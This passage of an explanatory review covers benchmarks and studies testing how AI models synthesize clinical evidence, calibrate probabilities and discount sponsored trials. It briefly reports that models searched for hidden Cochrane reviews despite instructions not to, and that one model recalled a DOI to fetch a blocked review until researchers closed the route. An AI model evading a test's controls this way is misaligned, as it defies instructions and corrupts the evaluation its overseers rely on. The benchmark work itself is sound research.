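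*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents SciConBench, the largest such test. It had 9,107 questions in January 2026, one for each valid Cochrane review, and monthly updates raised the total to 9,214 by October. The researchers turned each review's objectives into a question and used its authors' conclusions as the reference answer. They ran their main tests on the 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

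The researchers' software removed search results that came from Cochrane's website, had "Cochrane" or the review's title in the heading, or were published after the review. It also removed web pages that contained the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter had removed every copy of the reviews, but a few indirect sources, such as news reports, got through.

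Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that these precautions were necessary because the models searched for the Cochrane reviews even when instructed not to. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled the DOI of one review and used it to fetch the article from a database. The researchers then blocked that route.

The filter can also make the task harder than the one the reviewers faced. Reviewers who update a Cochrane review can read the previous version, while a model in the clean room can't see any page that mentions Cochrane, which could include a useful clinical guideline. Some earlier versions have a different title, though, and the filter may miss them.

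To score an answer, Jung and colleagues split it into single facts and had GPT-5.4 Mini compare each with the Cochrane review. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports five, contradicts one and does not mention four. Its precision is the share supported multiplied by one minus the share contradicted, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the answer covers four of the eight facts in the reviewers' conclusions, its recall is 0.5. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.47 in this example.

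The table shows the F1 scores of five systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025. The last two are OpenAI systems built for long research tasks, and the researchers tested them only with search.

| Model | From memory | Open search | Clean-room search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
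| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Searching helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lot, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the finished review was hidden, even though the model could still search the underlying literature. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with this clean-room search than from memory.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven of them in the clean room on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well above the next best, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.324). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.312 on the 180 questions it answered, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.299. The comparison with the older models is rough because they were tested on different reviews.

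An answer can score low even if most of it is true, because a true fact still lowers precision if the review does not mention it. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the reviewers' facts, more than any other model in the September test, but its precision was only 0.264. When GPT-5.1 answered in the clean room, the review did not mention 66% of the facts in the model's answer and contradicted only 4.5%.

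The scores also have no human benchmark. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers to 100 of the questions and got 0.95, which shows that the scoring method can give a correct answer a high score. But a second team of experts who wrote their own conclusions from the same literature would probably score well below 0.95, since they would choose different details to report.

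The researchers' reading of the models' work is more informative about how they handle certainty than the overall score is. The researchers found errors in combining the evidence in 18 of 20 records of how a model had reached its answer. Some models overstated evidence that the reviewers had called very uncertain, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only six records had errors in finding or choosing sources.

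### What a contradiction in half the answers means

Jung and colleagues also tested three products that people already use for health questions, with the Cochrane reviews available to them. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, had an F1 score of 0.522, Google AI Overview 0.384 and Google AI Mode 0.361. OpenEvidence's answers contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one fact in 50.8% of cases, AI Overview's in 56.3% and AI Mode's in 59.0%.

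These percentages depend heavily on answer length, because a single contradiction is enough for an answer to count. OpenEvidence's answers contained almost 30 facts each, and only 3.0% of all its facts contradicted the review. If contradictions at that rate were spread randomly, almost 60% of answers would contain at least one. Shorter answers with the same error rate per fact would contain a contradiction much less often.

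Scoring errors could also produce many of the contradictions. When two doctors independently labelled facts as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, they agreed 69% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with each of them about as often. If it wrongly marked one fact in 100 as a contradiction, about a quarter of OpenEvidence's answers would appear to contain a contradiction even if none did. The model may also have missed real contradictions, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 50.8%.

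The measure treats all contradictions alike, so an answer that gives the wrong number of trials counts the same as one that says a harmful drug is safe. A doctor would find it more useful to know how often answers misstate the direction of an effect or the certainty of the evidence.

### Finding an appraisal and making one

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) scored these things separately, using 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews first published between July and October 2026. Gumus tested four open-weight models that search two databases of medical papers before answering. All four ran on a single laptop, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

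Another open model, Gemma 4 31B, marked most parts of the answers against a list of points for each question. An answer earned three points for the right direction of effect and two for the size of the effect. It earned two more for a GRADE level no more than one step from the reviewers' level, and one for wording that matched the reviewers' level exactly. It could also earn points for its sources, for reporting harms and for giving a reason to lower the certainty. It lost points for errors such as citing a paper that the answering model had never retrieved. Full marks gave a score of 1.

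In the open condition, each model could find the Cochrane review and answered all 65 questions three times. In the clean-room condition, Gumus hid the review and everything published after its search, and each model answered 40 of the questions once.

| Model | Review available | Review hidden | Review hidden, completed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 0.432 | 0.640 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 0.570 | 0.584 |
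| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.876 | 0.434 | 0.560 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.320 | 0.621 |

The models earned the high scores in the first column mostly by reporting the reviewers' appraisal. They found the review in 83% to 87% of the open runs, but on average they retrieved only 4% to 6% of the studies it cited. Gumus counted a score below 0.6 as a failure, and 2.3% of answers failed when the model had read the review, compared with 29.8% when the model never found it.

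The drop in the second column exaggerates how badly the models weigh evidence. In 43 of the 160 clean-room runs, the model was still searching when it reached the 40-message limit, so it never answered and scored close to zero. Gumus doubled the limit for three models on 24 questions. Their average scores rose by about 0.29 for Muse Glimmer and Ornith and by 0.07 for Qwen.

The models also lost some points that they could not have earned. They almost never gave the pooled effect, but they saw only abstracts, which don't always contain enough information to calculate it. Gumus had Claude Opus 5.5 examine a sample of answers, including 17 failed ones from the clean room. Ten of these rated the certainty lower than the reviewers had, and in each case Claude concluded that the model had faithfully reported the evidence it could see. The scoring counted these lower ratings as errors, even though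 a model that finds only two of ten trials should be less certain than someone who has read all ten.

Even so, the completed clean-room answers averaged only 0.56 to 0.64, while the same models scored 0.82 to 0.88 on the same 40 questions when they could find the review. Together with the SciConBench results, this suggests that current models are much better at reporting a good appraisal than at making one.

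Users should therefore trust these systems more on questions that a recent systematic review has answered. A new drug may have no such review, so the model itself has to appraise the evidence, which often comes from trials that the manufacturer paid for.

An outdated review can also mislead a model. For one question, Qwen3.8 found a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its database record as replaced by newer reviews. The model did not look for them and reported low certainty, although the current review reported high certainty that there was no difference. A search system could prevent this error by checking for a newer version before the model reads a review.

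### Naming the right level but using the wrong words

When the review was available, the models named a GRADE level within one step of the reviewers' in 96% to 98% of runs. But their wording didn't match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, which made this their most common error. In 78% of these failures, the wording was too strong. For example, saying that a treatment "makes little or no difference" is too strong when the evidence for this is of low certainty.

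Models that had read the review still used wording that was too strong in 114 of 639 answers (18%). In 92% of all open runs that failed on wording, the model had named an acceptable level of certainty. Someone who reads only the first sentence of such an answer will think the evidence is stronger than it is, even if the correct GRADE level appears further down. The results on spin were similar, in that models recognised a problem but did not allow for it in their ratings.

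Wording failed in 48% of runs when the reviewers had rated the evidence as low-certainty, 29% when they had rated it moderate, 10% when high and 5% when very low. Perhaps a model keeps "very uncertain" because it is the main finding, but drops small words like "may" and "probably" when it rephrases a sentence.

A model could fail on wording without contradicting its own rating. The scoring accepted a certainty level one step away from the reviewers' but required wording that matched the reviewers' level exactly. A model that rated low-certainty evidence as moderate and wrote "probably" would get the points for the level but lose the point for wording, even though its wording matched its rating.

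Gumus also leaves open whether plain statements of "little or no difference" should count as too strong. These statements make up 92 of the 202 overstatements across both conditions. They should count as too strong under GRADE, because an estimate close to zero can be as uncertain as a large one. A patient who reads that a treatment makes no difference may give up on something that works.

The scoring criteria are the larger source of uncertainty. Gumus, a computer engineer, drafted them from the abstracts of the reviews, and physicians had not finished checking them when the results appeared in November 2026. Which model marks the answers seems to matter less for this result. A second model flagged wording failures in 27.7% of the completed open answers, compared with 26.3% for Gemma.

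The criteria can also be too lenient. In one clean-room run, Muse Glimmer rated the evidence as high-certainty and wrote that there was little or no difference, although the reviewers had found the effect very uncertain. Later in the answer, it rated the same evidence as low to very low certainty. Gemma accepted the second statement, and the answer scored 0.750.

### Can researchers read a grade from inside a model?

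Overstated answers might be easier to correct if models internally represent how strong the evidence is but do not express it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (June 2026), Tayebi Arasteh looked for such internal representations in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B, several sizes of Qwen3 and medical models such as MedGemma.

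When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh gave the models short clinical claims with known grades (high, moderate, low or very low) and recorded the activations at the end of each claim. A linear estimator then computed a score for each grade as a weighted sum of the activations. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the weights on 14,425 claims, without changing the language models themselves, and tested the estimator on 3,093 others.

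The AUROC for "low" is the percentage of the time that the estimator gives a random claim graded "low" a higher score for "low" than a random claim with another grade. Guessing gives 50. The median model's AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 71.8.

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade. The median model chose the correct one 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the true ones (−0.03), compared with 0.34 for the estimator. These figures exclude six models that gave no usable grades.

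The study's controls count against the conclusion that the models encode how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. A simple program that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the estimator achieved with any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to the word data made the predictions worse. The activations may therefore reflect little more than vocabulary. Claims about some topics tend to come from better trials, for example, so a word that identifies the topic also helps to predict the grade.

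The estimator also failed when the grading system changed. The claims came from sources that used three different systems. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the estimator on claims graded under two of the systems and tested it on claims graded under the third, the AUROC was 52.0. An estimator that had learned to judge evidence strength in general should have scored higher.

Another control tested whether the estimator was detecting truth instead of evidence strength. A claim can have strong evidence and still be false, as when a large trial overturns an established treatment. Tayebi Arasteh built a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated. In this set, the pattern in the activations that predicted the grade could not predict whether a claim was true (AUROC 50.4). Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models represent evidence strength separately from truth. But the AUROC for grade in the same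 set was 99.9, probably because the high-grade and low-grade claims came from different sources with different writing styles, so the result may only show that models represent style separately from truth.

Tayebi Arasteh also tried to change the models' output by adding the pattern for grade to their activations during generation, but this affected their stated certainty no more than adding a random pattern did. If their stated certainty depended on the pattern for grade, strengthening that pattern should have had a larger effect.

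The models' poor accuracy in stating grades is weak evidence too, because most of the true grades depend on information the models weren't given. About 96% of the graded claims (19,870 of 20,611) are findings of single trials from Trialstreamer, an automated database. Their grades depend on how each trial's risk of bias, estimated automatically, ranked among the trials in the database. The models' input was only a short statement of the finding. A human expert could hardly tell from such a statement whether the trial ranked in the middle or at the bottom, and might also do no better than chance.

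The estimator also had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of examples how common each grade was. Its median accuracy was 47%, but always answering "low" would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims. The gap of about 25 percentage points between the estimator and the stated grades is therefore a poor indication of which was better at judging evidence.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using an estimator or a word-based program to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check. Flagging claims with low or very low grades worked moderately well, with a median AUROC of 69.2. The estimator did not transfer to another grading system, so a hospital would have to test any such tool on its own kind of text before relying on it.

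A fairer test of whether a model can rate certainty would have it assess a whole body of evidence, assign a GRADE level and give reasons for each reduction. None of the three benchmarks does exactly this. MedEvidence supplies the studies but does not score a GRADE level. SciConBench scores certainty only as one kind of fact among many. EvidenceAgentBench scores the level, but mostly in cases where the model can copy it.

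### Does a different answer have to be wrong?

All three benchmarks treat Cochrane's conclusions as correct, but those conclusions are themselves judgements. GRADE ratings rely partly on risk-of-bias ratings, on which trained reviewers often disagree.

Reviewers can also interpret the same numbers differently. For 15 of the 65 questions in EvidenceAgentBench, the review's estimate and its wording supported different descriptions of the effect. For instance, a treatment might clearly reduce a symptom, but by so little that the reviewers say it makes no meaningful difference. Gumus accepted more than one description for these questions. A benchmark that accepts only one would mark some reasonable answers as wrong.

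Review conclusions also change over time. For 29 questions in EvidenceAgentBench, an earlier version of the same review had addressed the question in a comparable way, and the conclusion had changed for 11 of them. A model that disagrees with a review because it has found a newer trial may be right. But newer trials cannot explain much of the disagreement in these tests, because MedEvidence supplied the reviewers' own studies and both clean rooms excluded later publications.

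The objection is strongest against the overall scores. We don't know how closely a second expert team would match Cochrane, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.411 and 0.95 on SciConBench comes from model errors. The objection is weakest against the results on wording, because a model that reads a review that rates the certainty of the evidence as low and then writes that the treatment works has misreported its source, whether or not the reviewers chose the right rating.

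The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" on MedEvidence falls somewhere in between. If the models and the reviewers disagreed only at random, the models would be more cautious than the reviewers about as often as they were more confident. They were more confident more often, which suggests a real difference in standards. Cochrane's reviewers could in principle be the ones who are too cautious. Researchers could test this by checking whether large later trials on the disputed questions more often supported the models' definite answers or the reviewers' caution.

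## How can a model's weighing of evidence be measured?

A model's weighing of evidence can be measured by comparing how far one finding changes the probability it gives to a hypothesis with how far it should. This is a more direct test than checking whether the model agrees with a Cochrane review, since the model may have copied the review or the review may be wrong. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a drug works, then 80% after it is shown a favourable trial. The right size for this change depends on how likely a favourable result was if the drug did nothing, which can depend on who paid for the trial.

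### Weight of evidence

The calculation uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The Bayes factor of a finding is how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds.

The weight of evidence of a finding is the logarithm of its Bayes factor, which equals the change in log-odds that the finding should cause. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) associates the idea mainly with the statistician I. J. Good. A common unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans and a factor of 2 is about 3. The weights of several findings can be added if each is calculated given the findings before it. If a sponsor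 publishes the same trial twice, the second paper has a weight of zero.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Before any trial, the odds that a drug works are 1 to 1. In an independent trial, a favourable result has a probability of 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a favourable result raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to 80%. In a manufacturer-sponsored trial, the two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.4. The Bayes factor is about 2.1, so a favourable result raises the probability only to 68%.

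In the independent trial, an unfavourable result has a probability of 0.2 if the drug works and 0.8 if it doesn't. In the sponsored trial, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.6. The factor is 0.25 in both trials, so either unfavourable result lowers the probability that the drug works to 20%. Readers should therefore discount only the favourable result for sponsorship. The table compares the correct probabilities with those of three readers who make mistakes.

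| Reader | Favourable, independent | Favourable, sponsored | Unfavourable, independent | Unfavourable, sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 68% | 20% | 20% |
| Ignores the sponsor | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Halves the weight of every sponsored trial | 80% | 67% | 20% | 33% |
| Dismisses every sponsored trial | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The reader who halves the weight of every sponsored trial is almost exactly right when the result favours the drug. When the result is unfavourable, this reader is too generous to the drug, because a company's own trial that finds against its drug should not lose half its weight. A test that contained only favourable trials would miss this mistake.

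### Where the discount comes from

The invented numbers follow from a simple model of bias. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses *u* for the share of analyses that would not have produced a positive finding but researchers report as positive because of bias. If *u* is 0.25, a quarter of the unfavourable results become favourable. The probability of a favourable result rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.85 if the drug works, and from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it doesn't. The probability of an unfavourable result falls by a quarter in both cases, so the ratio between the two stays at 0.25.

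The model also limits how strongly a favourable trial can support a drug's effectiveness. Even if a sponsored trial were so large that chance errors disappeared, a quarter of such trials of useless drugs would still look favourable. The Bayes factor therefore could not exceed 1 / 0.25 = 4, the same as for the much smaller independent trial. Goodman and Greenland (2007), responding to the original paper, objected that such a model severely reduces the evidential value of every study. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the original paper's examples range from 0.1% to 85% credibility, and presented the limit as useful.

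The ceiling is reasonable if sponsors can turn any failure into a success. It is too low if they can mainly do this with borderline results, because bias then can't easily explain a very large effect in a well-run trial. A test of models should therefore include both strong and weak results, and should not require the same discount for both.

Hidden trials can produce almost the same discount without any bias inside a trial. Suppose the company runs three independent trials and publishes one favourable result if it gets any. The probability of at least one favourable result is 0.992 if the drug works and 0.488 if it doesn't, which gives a factor of 2.0. If a registry shows that the company ran only one trial, the factor goes back up to 4. A model that weighs provenance well should reduce its discount when the registry rules out hidden trials. It should reduce the discount less if the bias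 came from an unfair comparator.

### Scoring probabilities

When the truth is known, testers can score the model's probabilities directly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds. In the example, 68% of the drugs with a favourable sponsored trial work. A forecast of 68% has an expected score of 0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68² = 0.218, compared with 0.232 for a model that ignores the sponsor and forecasts 80%.

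That difference of 0.014 is small compared with the chance variation in which drugs work. A tester would need about 470 favourable sponsored trials, all of drugs whose true effects were known, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is a strong reason to also show the model two versions of the same trial and compare its answers, because that comparison doesn't depend on which drugs work.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the hypotheses turn out to be true. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is how well a model gives true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a model that gave every true hypothesis 20% and every false one 10% would have perfect discrimination but poor calibration.

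### A large test in biology

Igoe and colleagues applied these measures in October 2026 to EDB-Bio, their benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, the model sees up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. An experiment that the model never sees determines whether it counts as true.

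In one example, the hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a bowel cancer cell line. The evidence includes two experiments in which the drug raised the gene's activity in other cell lines, once strongly and once slightly. Most of the other results come from unrelated drugs. The model inferred that the drug would probably raise the gene's activity here too, and gave the hypothesis a probability of 20%.

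Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller open model Qwen3-30B-A3B in July 2026. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, on the benchmark. Two output a probability in words, with or without reasoning first, and were trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained with cross-entropy, another strictly proper scoring rule. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of hypotheses that were true.

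| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

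Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses much better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than a constant guess of 50% would get. Their probabilities were too low on average, partly because half the hypotheses are true by design, whereas only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect. Telling the models to start from 50% somewhat improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

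Much of the gap also disappears with a simple correction. Igoe and colleagues fitted a formula that stretches and shifts each model's log-odds without changing the order of its answers. This improved Claude's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200, close to that of the two versions of Ibis0 that state probabilities in words. The classifier improved to 0.171 and stayed clearly ahead of Claude, so its training had improved more than the scale of its probabilities. Fitting the formula requires hypotheses from the same field that are already known to be true or false, so it would not help with a new kind of question.

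### Are the updates the right size?

A model could score well by using prior knowledge of the field instead of the evidence. Igoe and colleagues therefore had the models assess 768 of the test hypotheses first with no evidence, then with one result added at a time, up to 16. The change in log-odds after each result is the weight the model gave it.

To check whether these weights were the right size, they compared cases in which the model started from a similar probability. If a result raises the model's odds tenfold, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times as high as in cases where the model's odds hardly changed. The update slope summarises this comparison. A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large.

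Every model's slope was below 1. For Qwen3 without reasoning it was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0 without reasoning had a slope of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so a model can give good final probabilities even when its updates along the way are too large.

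The slopes probably exaggerate how much the models that answer in words overreact. These models can give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and the test asked each question only once. Some of the apparent updates are therefore random, which lowers the slope. Randomness cannot explain the classifier's slope of 0.41, because the classifier always gives the same answer to the same question. The slope of 0.89 for Ibis0 leaves out the 68% of steps at which its answer did not change, so it is little help in judging whether Ibis0 updated often enough.

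Claude's individual updates were large, but after all 16 results its odds had moved towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 decibans, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. Many of the results had little bearing on the hypothesis, and 88% of those in the drug data were inconclusive.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that models updated less than Bayes' theorem requires. They tested small models (at most 14 billion parameters) that had not been trained as assistants. They used the probabilities a model gave to words to calculate how much more likely someone whose favourite author was Jane Austen would be to make a statement such as "I prefer reading social observers" than someone who preferred Shakespeare. They then checked whether reading the statement shifted the model's odds between the two authors by that amount.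 For the largest model in each family, the shift was between 33% and 48% of the expected size.

The two results can both be true because Imran and colleagues compared each model with its own expectations, while Igoe and colleagues compared models with real outcomes. The first method doesn't require knowing the truth, so it would be useful for testing how models weigh provenance. A tester could ask a model how often company-funded trials succeed when a drug works and when it doesn't, then check whether its response to such a trial matches those two answers. This would distinguish a model that lacks information about sponsorship bias from one that has the information but doesn't apply it, as happened with spin.

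### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. To test this, Igoe and colleagues placed one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or last among ten and kept everything else the same. The classifier's odds were 1.0 deciban higher when the result came first than when it came later, enough to move a probability from 50% to 56%. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the odds were 0.7 decibans higher. Claude's odds were 0.3 decibans lower when the result came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect.

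They also paired a supporting result with an invented copy that pointed in the opposite direction. The weight of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's weight for the pair differed from that sum by 0.3 decibans, Claude's by 1.6 and that of Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.5. Training reduced Qwen3's error to below 1 deciban in the two versions of Ibis0 that answer in words, but only to 4.2 in the classifier.

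These errors matter for a test of provenance because the effect it measures is small. In the invented example, the discount for sponsorship is 2.7 decibans, so an inconsistency of 1.6 decibans could hide more than half of it. A tester who shows a model several trials at once would have to vary the order of the trials and average the answers.

### Which skills carry over to a new field?

Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. This produced between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score that came from training on all three. Nearly all of this smaller improvement came from better calibration. The classifier was hardly better than before training at separating true from false hypotheses in the new field, and it was slightly worse when that field was genetics.

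The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field, so a model that learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would look well calibrated in all of them. A test of provenance should therefore use medical fields that differ in the share of drugs that work. It should also exclude some fields and types of flaw from any training data. Otherwise a model could do well by learning patterns specific to one literature.

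Some test answers in EDB-Bio also appear in its training data, as evidence for other hypotheses. This affects 53% of the genetics hypotheses, 10% of those on genes that cancer cells need and under 1% of those on drugs. Removing them changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005.

Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same approach could test how models react to conflicts of interest or the authors' institutions. They did not test this, and all the evidence in EDB-Bio consists of structured summaries of experiments with no funding statement.

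### Have researchers scored a discount for motive before?

The closest precedent is *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which measured models' opinions of a recommended product, such as an investment or a medical treatment. It varied how close the recommender was to the listener and how much the recommender would earn. It then compared the models' opinions with a formula from psychology, in which a speaker weighs their own gain against the listener's, and the listener works backwards from the recommendation to what the product is probably worth.

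Models that answer without reasoning first followed the formula closely, with correlations above 0.78. Reasoning models followed it less closely, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72. When Wu and colleagues gave models the text of 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations substantially.

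The drop suggests that a test of provenance should use realistic papers, because a model may react sensibly to a one-line story about a paid adviser but overlook a funding statement at the end of a long article. Wu and colleagues also had the model judge all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which made the differences between them obvious. A tester should therefore show each version of a trial in a separate conversation.

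Correlation is not enough to score the size of a discount either, because a model's discounts would correlate perfectly with the correct ones even if they were all a tenth of the right size.

### A matched-pair test of provenance

A tester could start with realistic reports of trials of invented drugs. For each trial, the tester would write versions that differ in one feature, such as the funder, the registration or a design flaw, and write each version once with a favourable result and once with an unfavourable one. The tester would ask the model for the probability that the drug works before and after showing it the report. The table gives the change in probability that the tester should expect.

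| Feature that differs | Effect on a favourable result | Effect on an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer paid instead of a public body | Smaller rise | The same fall, or a larger one |
| The main outcome is not the registered one | Smaller rise | The same fall, or a larger one |
| Poor measurement makes real benefits hard to detect | Smaller rise | Smaller fall |
| An irrelevant line about the paper's formatting | No change | No change |

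Unlike the first two, poor measurement hides real benefits instead of creating false ones. If it cut the chance of detecting a working drug from 0.8 to 0.5, the probability that the drug works in the earlier example would be 71% after a favourable result and 38% after an unfavourable one. A model that treats every warning sign the same way would fail in at least one row.

The model's answers would yield three separate scores.

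**Detection** measures whether the model can tell which reports have the feature when asked. The measure must include false alarms as well as correct warnings, because a model could flag every report that has the feature by distrusting everything. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) addresses the same problem in studying how models respond to users who contradict them, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. It uses signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to tell the two situations apart from its general readiness to give in. Suppose one model flags 90% of flawed trials and 80% of sound ones, while another flags 70% of flawed trials and 20% of sound ones. On the usual scale, where 0 means no ability to tell flawed trials from sound ones, the first model scores 0.44 and the second 1.37, although the first finds more flaws.

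**Direction** measures whether the probability moves the right way when the feature changes. The question should be about the drug and not mention bias, since models often recognise a problem only when asked about it.

**Size** is how the model's discount compares with a reference discount. If a model's estimate is 80% after the independent trial and 74% after the sponsored one, its discount is about 1.5 decibans, a little over half the correct 2.7. Decibans are used because the same discount can be a different number of percentage points depending on the model's starting estimate. If a drug already has a 90% chance of working, a favourable result should raise that to 97% if the trial is independent and 95% if it is sponsored, so the correct gap is two points.

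Some combinations should include both a flaw and a company sponsor. If the sponsor biased the trial by using an unfair comparator, a model that discounts the trial for its comparator and then fully discounts it for its funding counts the same problem twice.

### Where would the reference discount come from?

Researchers use "meta-epidemiological" studies to measure how features of trials shift their results, and *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* reviews 80 of these studies. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* describes the matched design, in which researchers compare trials with similar patients, treatments, comparators and outcomes. Researchers often report the result as a ratio of odds ratios. If a drug's odds ratio for relapse is 0.60 in trials with a certain flaw and 0.75 in similar trials without it, the ratio is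 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, and the flaw is associated with an overestimate of the drug's benefit.

The best-known figure on funding, the ratio of 1.27 from the Cochrane review of sponsorship, cannot serve as a reference on its own because it measures only how often results are favourable. The review also found 19 papers on how sponsorship relates to effect size, but their results were too varied to pool.

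Success rates alone cannot show how strongly a favourable sponsored trial supports a drug. In the invented example, if half of all drugs work, 50% of independent trials and 62.5% of sponsored trials have favourable results, a ratio of 1.25. But the same ratio would arise without any bias if 71% of the drugs that companies tested worked. A favourable sponsored result would then justify a 91% probability that the drug works, instead of 68%.

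Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, reduced this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Whether one drug works better than another should not depend on who tests it. Oostrom found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but publication bias was important, and Oostrom suggests that preregistering trials may help.

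One pair of antidepressants, Effexor and Prozac, illustrates the method. According to ScienceBlog, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, and in one of the three trials with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so a reference discount has to be estimated from many such pairs.

A shift in the measured effect still has to be converted into a Bayes factor. Suppose a trial has a standard error of 0.1, a working drug has an effect of 0.3, a useless drug has none, and sponsorship adds 0.1 to the measured effect. In an independent trial, a significant benefit is 34 times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one. In a sponsored trial, it is only about six times as likely. If the drug had a 50% chance of working before the trial, a significant benefit raises that to 97% if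 the trial was independent and 85% if it was sponsored.

In this version of the example, an unfavourable result counts for more when the company paid for the trial. It lowers the probability to 13% in an independent trial and to 2% in a sponsored one, because the drug failed despite the help. The model of bias that Ioannidis used predicts no difference. Until researchers know which mechanism is more common, a fair test should accept a language model giving unfavourable results from sponsored trials the same weight as independent ones or more, and mark it down only for giving them less.

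The reference is even weaker for trial registration. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* found a trend but no statistically significant difference between registered and unregistered trials, though by its own account the study may have been too small. A test could still check how models react when a registry entry contradicts the trial's paper, since a contradiction is much more informative than whether an entry exists.

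### The average and the single trial

The hardest problem is that a reference discount describes an average, while a model judges one trial at a time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting randomised trials, points out that a conflict of interest implies a risk of influence but does not show wrongdoing.

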